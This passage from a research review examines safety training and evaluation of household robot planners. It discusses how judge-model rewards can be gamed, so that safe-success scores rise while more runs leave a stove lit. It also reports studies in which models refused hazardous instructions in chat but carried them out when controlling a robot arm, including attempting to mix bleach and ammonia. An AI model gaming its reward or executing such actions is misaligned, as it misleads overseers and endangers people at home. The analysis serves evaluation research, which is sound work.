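A judge that looks at a kitchen after cooking could produce the same effect, because a pot of cooked noodles is easier to see than the position of a burner knob. Suppose the judge gives 0.85 to a finished run with the stove off, 0.80 to a finished run with the stove on, and 0.20 to an unfinished run in which the planner never lit the stove. With $\beta = 0.5$, the shares change as follows.

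| Outcome | Judge's score | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not finished, stove never lit | 0.20 | 60.0% | 30.6% |
| Finished, stove left on | 0.80 | 30.0% | 50.7% |
| Finished, stove off | 0.85 | 10.0% | 18.7% |

The share of runs that leave a burner lit rises from 30% to 51%, yet SSR nearly doubles, which a paper could report as a safety gain. Safety recall is less misleading here because it rises only from 25% to 27%. In the earlier example of a planner that gave up cooking, only recall was misleading, so a study needs to report both metrics, along with the share of all runs that end with a hazard.

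Luo and colleagues also found a fix for the drawer task, but it would hide skipped protective steps. They put every object that the instruction does not name back in its starting position, re-render the video frames and have Robometer score the new ones. The wrong drawer then appears not to have moved, so opening it no longer looks like progress. Before training, runs that open the wrong drawer score an average of 0.19 under this method, compared with 0.27 for all runs. But "cook the noodles" does not name the stove, so the same procedure would show the stove off in every frame, whether or not the planner had turned it off.

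No household planner covered here was trained on a judge model's assessment of whether its final scene was safe. SafeBranch uses a judge model only to filter its training pairs. ShieldVLA, however, trains movement models on safety scores from a vision-language model, so it is the first place to look for scores that rise without the home becoming safer.

### Checks that would expose the gaming

The most direct test for needless protection compares scenes that differ only in the hazard. If a planner wipes 80% of stained plates and 75% of clean ones, it has learned to wipe plates whether or not they are stained. Wang and colleagues offer 400 harmless instructions that resemble dangerous ones, such as putting a ceramic bowl in the microwave instead of a metal one. Lee and colleagues built their extra-object scenes in matched pairs, with a hazardous object in one and a harmless object in the other,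 and released the set. Their main results combine the two kinds of scene, but anyone who reruns the test could report them separately after adding a safety condition for each hazardous object.

Counting unneeded steps takes little more than computing time. In a simulator, software can delete one command from a finished plan and run the rest. If the plan still reaches the goal and meets every condition, the test flags that command as unnecessary. Deleting commands in pairs would also catch a planner that opens a cabinet for no reason and shuts it again. The test would wrongly flag steps that guard against unlisted hazards, so a person should check a sample of the flagged steps before anyone penalizes them.

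Researchers can test whether a planner has learned about hazards or only about the list by withholding some predicates from training. For instance, they could leave out every pair about running taps, then test the planner on tasks that use the sink. Lee and colleagues balanced the types of hazard between their training and test tasks, which allows a fair comparison of methods but doesn't show whether a planner can handle hazards missing from its training. A related test, removing help that planners had during training, has already exposed one false gain. Planners trained with the critic's advice in their prompts lost much or all of their safety without it.

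Only people can find the hazards that nobody listed. Reviewers should see the final scene without the list of conditions and write down whatever they would want to fix before leaving the house. *IS-Bench* has five camera views per scene, so a test of 32 tasks produces 160 pictures. The reviewers would also need the list of commands, because a final picture cannot show that the planner wiped the plate too late. People seem to agree reasonably well when judging risks. Wang and colleagues had experts relabel the risks in their unsafe instructions without seeing the original labels, and 92.3% of the labels matched.

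If a judge model supplies the reward, it can be partly checked before training. Luo and colleagues run the untrained robot, have a person or the simulator label each outcome, and compare the judge's average scores. For the drawer task, they flag the judge if its average score for wrong-drawer runs is higher than its average for all runs. Their method correctly predicted the results of all nine of their studies, and seven of those predictions were made before training. It needs at most 512 runs, compared with 5,040 for a single round of training.

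The untrained planner in SafeBranch shows how easily a household judge could fail this check. The planner finished one task safely and 20 unsafely, and did not finish the other 11. If a judge gave 0.8 to every finished task and 0.2 to every unfinished one, the average score would be 0.59. All 20 unsafe runs would score above that average, so training on that judge would make unsafe runs more common.

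## Whether learned protective steps carry over to new objects, tasks and homes

A few hundred training examples cannot cover everything in a real home. Suppose a planner has learned in one simulator to turn off the stove after cooking noodles. Whether that lesson carries over is really five questions:

- **New clutter:** does it still turn off the stove when there is a vase on the worktop?
- **New target object:** does it turn off the stove after cooking rice?
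- **New hazard type:** does it turn off a running tap, if no training example involved water?
- **New simulator:** does it turn off the stove where the pictures and commands are different?
- **Physical robot:** does it turn off a real stove?

A planner can pass the tests for clutter and target objects with one fixed rule about stoves, but to turn off the tap it must have learned something broader than its examples.

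### New clutter and new target objects

Lee and colleagues tested SafeBranch on two altered versions of *IS-Bench*. ObjectShift adds one object to each scene. TaskShift replaces the object named in the instruction with one that no original task targets. Both keep the original safety conditions, so the planner needs the same protective steps, such as closing the refrigerator after taking something out. Each cell gives SR / SSR / SRec.

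| Training | New clutter (147 tasks) | New target object (138 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.899 / 0.051 / 0.243 | 0.803 / 0.048 / 0.295 |
| SFT only | 0.714 / 0.347 / 0.390 | 0.755 / 0.434 / 0.689 |
| DPO on whole runs | 0.613 / 0.118 / 0.245 | 0.748 / 0.075 / 0.253 |
| APO-zero on branch pairs, no SFT | 0.796 / 0.306 / 0.562 | 0.870 / 0.391 / 0.632 |
| SafeBranch | 0.819 / 0.355 / 0.589 | 0.694 / 0.469 / 0.795 |

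SafeBranch multiplied safe completions by seven on one set and by ten on the other, but task success fell by 8 and 11 points. A fall of that size may be avoidable, because the planner trained on the same pairs with a different preference loss, APO-zero, completed more TaskShift tasks than the untrained planner.

SFT alone did almost as well as SafeBranch on safe success. It trailed by 0.8 points on ObjectShift and 3.5 on TaskShift, and both gaps are smaller than the standard error, which is nearly 6 points with about 140 tasks in each set. Imitating safe actions therefore accounts for most of the improvement, as it did on the 32 original test tasks. SafeBranch had a clearer lead in safety recall, so the preference stage probably added protective steps, though often not every step a task required.

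The ObjectShift and TaskShift results for the untrained and SafeBranch planners may be swapped. ObjectShift is stated to have 147 tasks and TaskShift 138, but these planners' success and safe success rates on each test match whole numbers of tasks only if the other test's size is used. The APO-zero rates fit the stated sizes. If the results are swapped, SafeBranch's safe success rate is 46.9% with new clutter (ObjectShift) and 35.5% with new target objects (TaskShift). It would then trail the GPT-4o critic by about 6 points on ObjectShift and 26 on TaskShift, instead of 15 to 17 on both.

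Pooling the two sets avoids the problem. With SafeBranch, safe completions rose from 14 to 118 out of 285, while completed tasks fell from 242 to 215. The rise in safe completions is far too large to be chance. SFT's pooled safe completion rate is about 39%, compared with 41% for SafeBranch.

### How new the altered tasks were

Lee and colleagues trained on 78 tasks and held out 32, but they do not say whether they built the altered sets from the held-out tasks alone. They almost certainly used other tasks too for ObjectShift, because each source task received one harmless and one hazardous addition, so 32 tasks could supply at most 64 of its 147 scenes.

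The other 83 or more must come from the training tasks or from the 51 *IS-Bench* tasks that define no hazard. Few can be hazard-free, because finishing such a task always counts as a safe success, and the untrained planner had only about seven of those while finishing most of the set. Roughly half of ObjectShift therefore seems to consist of training tasks with one object added. (This assumes that they did not count alternative versions of a task, of which the benchmark has many, as separate sources.)

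TaskShift is harder to check because the paper does not include the table of substitutions. Building TaskShift from the held-out tasks alone would have required more than four versions of each task.

The scores also suggest that the two altered sets overlap with the training tasks. The untrained planner's safety recall is similar on the held-out tasks (0.273) and the altered sets (0.243 and 0.295). SafeBranch's recall is 0.467 on the held-out tasks but higher on the altered sets (0.589 and 0.795), which are supposed to be harder. A different mix of hazards could also explain this difference. Either way, the 32 held-out tasks are better evidence about new chores, and SafeBranch completed nine of them safely.

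The added clutter is modest too. In 69 of 99 cases, the harmless addition was a bowl.

### Which protective steps carried over

The breakdown by hazard covers both altered sets together.

| Hazard type | Conditions met by SafeBranch | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Falling object | 29 of 37 | 78% |
| Chemical | 86 of 141 | 61% |
| Collision or tripping | 190 of 339 | 56% |
| Electric shock | 11 of 30 | 37% |
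| Food contamination | 14 of 41 | 34% |
| Fire | 7 of 30 | 23% |
| Water spill | 0 of 12 | 0% |
| **Total** | **337 of 630** | **53%** |

Collision and chemical conditions make up 76% of the total, compared with 40% in the original benchmark. Many of them only require the planner to close something. Fire conditions make up 5% of the total, compared with 19% in the original. If the hazards were in their original proportions, the same recall for each type would give an overall recall of 41% instead of 53%.

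The planner met none of the twelve water conditions, which is surprising because turning off the sink is the final correction in the fan-cleaning run that Lee and colleagues use to explain their method. Twelve is a small sample, but a planner that had learned to turn off taps reliably would have met some of them. It also left most fire conditions unmet, which is a poor result because fire could do the most damage.

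The 78% for falling objects looks much better, but Lee and colleagues give no breakdown for the untrained planner, which may already have put objects down safely. The breakdown's total of 53% is also lower than SafeBranch's recall on either set in the main results, which would be impossible if the breakdown and the main results counted the same conditions. The breakdown may include conditions that the planner never triggered.

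### A new simulator with new training

*SafeBranch* also reports a test on *SafetyALFRED*, whose simulated kitchens, commands and hazard categories differ from those of *IS-Bench*. The planner chose the correct action for 43.8% of hazards, up from 27.4%. Lee and colleagues call this cross-simulator transfer, but they had trained the planner on 367 new pairs from *SafetyALFRED*.

They built these pairs from recorded runs because they had no live simulator to rewind. At each recorded hazard, they prompted the planner for its next action, then prompted it again with the hazard category named. If the second action matched the benchmark's safe action, it became the preferred output and the first became the rejected one. They then removed the category name from the prompt. This produced 506 pairs from 736 hazards, and a GPT-4o judge kept 367 of them.

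The result therefore shows that the recipe works in another simulator. Lee and colleagues report no score for the *IS-Bench* planner on *SafetyALFRED* without further training, so the result doesn't show whether a planner trained in one simulator protects a home in another. Testing this would take little computation, because the runs are already recorded and the planner would only have to produce one answer for each of the 617 hazards in the test, with the new commands listed in its prompt.

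SLoSa also does not test transfer. Xu and colleagues trained a separate planner for each of their two household simulators, starting from the same general-purpose model each time. They fairly describe this as a test of whether their training method applies to household tasks. Running each planner in the other simulator would have tested transfer.

### Hazard types with no training pairs

The *SafetyALFRED* results include a small test of new hazard types, because two of the five types produced no training pairs. The counts can be inferred from the rates Lee and colleagues give, because only one set of whole numbers fits those rates and adds up to 617.

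| Hazard | Training pairs | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsanitary conditions | 144 | 155 of 246 | 175 of 246 |
| Property damage | 123 | 5 of 145 | 62 of 145 |
| Appliance misuse | 100 | 6 of 124 | 25 of 124 |
| Falls and trips | 0 | 0 of 64 | 5 of 64 |
| Spoilage | 0 | 3 of 38 | 3 of 38 |
| **Total** | **367** | **169 of 617** | **270 of 617** |

Of the 101 additional correct actions, 96 came from categories with training pairs. The only evidence of transfer to new hazard types is the other five, all in falls and trips, which rose from 0% to 7.8%. Spoilage did not change. If hazards were independent, two equally good planners would produce a split as uneven as five to zero about 6% of the time, but hazards from the same recorded run are not fully independent.

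Such transfer may still be possible. These two categories had no pairs because the planner never gave an acceptable answer, even when the prompt named the category, so they are probably among the hardest hazards for this model. A fairer test would withhold a category that the planner can learn, such as property damage, and check whether training on the others improves the planner's answers in that category.

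Some of the gain in the other categories may come from learning the benchmark's preferred answers. An action counts as correct only if it matches the benchmark's action, and the preferred answer in every training pair had passed the same check. The published results omit accuracy at moments without a hazard, so they don't show whether the training led to needless protective steps. They also don't report fire as a separate category, although Torres-Fonseca and colleagues included it when they introduced the benchmark, so there is no figure for stoves.

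### SafeGen-LLM's claim of cross-domain generalization

Fan and colleagues claim more than the other studies do, stating in their abstract that SafeGen-LLM generalizes to novel safety properties in various domains. That would be valuable in a home, where a planner constantly encounters rules that its developers did not write down.

Their experiments do not test whether the planners can handle domains absent from training. They define cross-domain generalization as producing safe and successful plans for any problem in a given collection of domains, all of which may have been used in training. For the cross-domain test, they trained each planner on all four domains at once, then gave it 50 new problems from each. In the other test, they trained and tested Mistral-7B on Blocksworld alone.

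The safety rules in the test problems also come from the training domains. Each domain has its own kinds of constraint, such as a limit on the ferry's load, and Fan and colleagues report no test on a kind of constraint left out of training. The test problems differ from the training problems in their starting positions, goals and objects. The household equivalent would be a new kitchen layout with the same chores and the same rules. The paper's conclusion describes the result more accurately, as generalization to unseen problems across a set of training domains.

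A stronger test would need little new work. Fan and colleagues could train on three of their four domains and test on the fourth, holding out each domain in turn. They could also remove all ordering rules from training and include them only in the test prompts.

The researchers did run one test in formats new to the planner, which had trained only on PDDL3 problems. They rewrote the test problems in ordinary English and in JSON, a structured text format.

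| Input | Safe and successful | Safety violations |
|---|---|---|
| PDDL3 | 95.5% | 0.5% |
| JSON | 92.5% | 2.5% |
| English | 84.0% | 4.0% |

Planning skill mostly carried over to the new format. But in English, violations increased from one plan in 200 to eight, even though the prompt still contained the rules. The numbers are small, but the increase matters for household robots because people will usually give them rules in ordinary language.

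### From written plans to a physical robot

SafeGen-LLM and SLoSa both include Blocksworld trials on a desktop robot arm. In SafeGen-LLM's demonstration, an unsafe sequence made blocks collide, but the trained planner's sequence did not. In SLoSa's trials, the arm completed only one more task with the final planner than with the version trained by SFT alone.

These trials test whether a robot arm can carry out the plans, but they provide little evidence of whether a planner can detect hazards in a real room. In SLoSa, a separate vision-language model turned the camera images into a formal problem, so the planner received the same kind of text as in training.

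A model that refuses dangerous instructions in text may not refuse them when it controls a robot, though this evidence is about refusal rather than adding protective steps. In *Refuses in Chat, Complies with Arms*, Sun, Leet and colleagues (2026) gave seven recent models five hazardous instructions, such as putting a can of compressed air on a burner or a power bank in a pot of water. They varied the way each model had to respond to the same instruction.

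| What the model does | Instructions refused |
|---|---|
| Tells a user how to do it | 73% |
| Writes a plan as a robot's controller | 84% |
| Writes control code, without pictures | 25% |
| Moves the simulated arm, using camera images | 19% |
| Moves the simulated arm, with the objects also named | 18% |

Failure to recognize the objects cannot explain the whole drop in refusals, because naming the objects did not help. Given the same list of objects, models refused the burner, toaster and power-bank instructions in 172 of 210 samples when they wrote plans, but in none when they controlled the arm. GPT-5.6 Sol refused every text request from a user but none of its trials on the real arm.

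The results in simulation closely matched those on the real arm. When six of the models controlled the position of the arm's grippers, they refused 18% of 612 trials on the real arm and 19% in simulation. When three models controlled the joint angles instead, they refused 41% on the real arm and 31% in simulation. Most of the loss therefore happened between writing and acting, and moving from simulation to a real arm added none. However, the simulation closely copied the real table and arm, and simulated homes rarely match the home where a robot will work that closely.

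This raises a concern about Safe-Align, which trains and tests models on complete written plans. The concern applies less to SafeBranch, whose planner chooses one action at a time from pictures, as a robot would. But Sun and colleagues tested general-purpose models with ordinary safety training, not models trained to add protective steps. A model that fails to refuse an instruction might also still turn off a burner afterwards.

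On the real arm, only 12 of 214 safety refusals came after the model had started the task. Sun and colleagues think models check for harm at the start and rarely again. A lit burner usually becomes a residual hazard only later, so a planner that checks this way would miss it.

Some models also saw the object but did not work out the danger. In one set of 22 trials, Claude Fable 5.1 read the bleach and ammonia labels in 21 and still tried to mix the two liquids in 18 of those. In the 174 runs where a model went ahead with the burner task, it never mentioned pressure, explosion or flammability, although the same models mentioned these hazards when asked in text. Training a planner to act on what it already knows may therefore be as important as teaching it new facts about hazards.

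### Experience gathered after training

A household robot may also keep learning from its own chores. *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested models that keep their weights fixed but store notes on past tasks and retrieve the most relevant ones for each new task. In the household test, the models stored notes only on harmless tasks, then received dangerous instructions.

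All seven models carried out more of the dangerous instructions with the notes than without them. The share rose from 21.2% to 29.0% for GPT-4o, from 30.1% to 39.0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, and from 24.5% to 36.4% for DeepSeek V3.2. In a second experiment, the models added notes as they worked. When Zhao and colleagues replaced these notes with extra instructions of the same length, compliance stayed close to its original level or fell below it, so the increase came from the content of the notes rather than the length of the prompt.

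Zhao and colleagues attribute the increase in unsafe behavior to the notes, which describe how to finish tasks but never when to stop. Part of the increase has a less worrying cause. In the household cases they inspected, 18% to 39% of the changes from safe to unsafe, depending on the model, happened mainly because the notes taught the model the correct output format. Without the notes, the models had been harmless in these cases partly because they got the format wrong.

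A robot could lose protective steps in a similar way. If it stores every run that reached its goal, its notes on cooking will include runs that left the stove on, and it may copy them. This is a conjecture, since Zhao and colleagues did not test omitted steps. Notes can also improve safety. Sima and colleagues' memory system stored instructions for dealing with hazards and more than doubled safe success on *IS-Bench*. A developer could therefore store only runs that passed a safety check. Storing refusals reduced harm in Zhao's experiments, but the models then refused more harmless tasks.

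### A larger test for trained planners

*CAPSafe* (Farag, Stoyanchev and colleagues, 2026) tests planners in scenes closer to the clutter of a real home. The scenes for its 243 planning tasks average 96 objects and 12 potential hazards. About seven of the hazards are conditions to check after the task, such as a stove left on or a cabinet left open. The planner receives a full text description of the scene and writes its whole plan at once.

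Farag and colleagues prompted nine models without fine-tuning any of them as planners, so their results provide a baseline but don't show whether trained protective steps carry over. Gemini 3 Pro's safe success rate was 35.8% with ordinary examples in the prompt and 78.2% with examples of safe plans, written safety guidelines and a chance to revise its plan. Qwen3-32B, a text-only relative of SafeBranch's planner, started at 15.6% and reached 31.3% at best.

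Farag and colleagues stress the gap between recognizing unsafe actions and planning safely. Qwen3-32B correctly identified 91.8% of unsafe actions when it judged them one at a time, but its plans were free of hazards in only 28% to 51% of tasks, depending on the prompt. The number of hazards could explain much of this gap, even if the model has no special weakness in planning. A planner with a 91.8% chance of handling each of 12 hazards correctly, independently of the others, would handle all 12 correctly only 36% of the time.

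Including examples of safe plans in the prompt helped the open models more than written guidelines did. For Qwen2.5-72B, safe success rose from 16.0% to 39.5% with the examples, but only to 18.5% with the guidelines. This is encouraging for training on examples, but each prompt included the two examples most similar to the task, so the model may have copied the steps it needed.

Researchers could run this test on a SafeBranch or Safe-Align planner without training it further. They would have to sort the test's 41 causes of hazard into those that resemble the planner's training examples and those that do not. If the planner improved only on the familiar causes, that would mean it had learned to handle a list of specific hazards, without the learning carrying over to new ones.

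### An experiment that could show a general habit

The experiment has to withhold a whole kind of protective step from training. If it withholds only running taps, a planner could pass with the rule "turn off whatever you turned on", learned from stoves. Lee and colleagues sort the conditions in *IS-Bench* into three groups, which suggests a way to do this. In the first group, the planner has to return something to a safe state, for example by turning it off or closing it. The second concerns where an object is, and the third concerns two objects that must not be together.

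Researchers could train a planner only on turning things off and closing them, then test it on the other two groups. In one test scene, a bottle of oil might be on the stove before cooking. Closing or switching something off would not help, because the planner has to move the bottle. In a matching scene, the bottle would be on a shelf, where it can stay.

| What training taught the planner | Oil on the stove | Oil on the shelf |
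|---|---|---|
| To turn things off and close them | Rarely moves it | Rarely moves it |
| To tidy everything | Usually moves it | Usually moves it |
| To look for hazards and remove them | Usually moves it | Rarely moves it |

The comparison needs two controls. One is the same model with an equal amount of training on ordinary chores, because any practice in a simulator can make a planner better at using the simulator's commands. The other is the untrained model with a safety reminder in its prompt.

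The same planner should then be tested in a second simulator without any training there. If it still removes the hazard, a trial in a real kitchen could begin with hazards that are easy to reverse, such as an open cabinet or a running tap.

The test sets would have to be larger. A test needs about 90 conditions per planner to have the usual 80% chance of detecting a rise in recall from 25% to 45%, but SafeBranch's altered sets contain 30 for fire and 12 for water. Researchers would also need several training runs with different random seeds.
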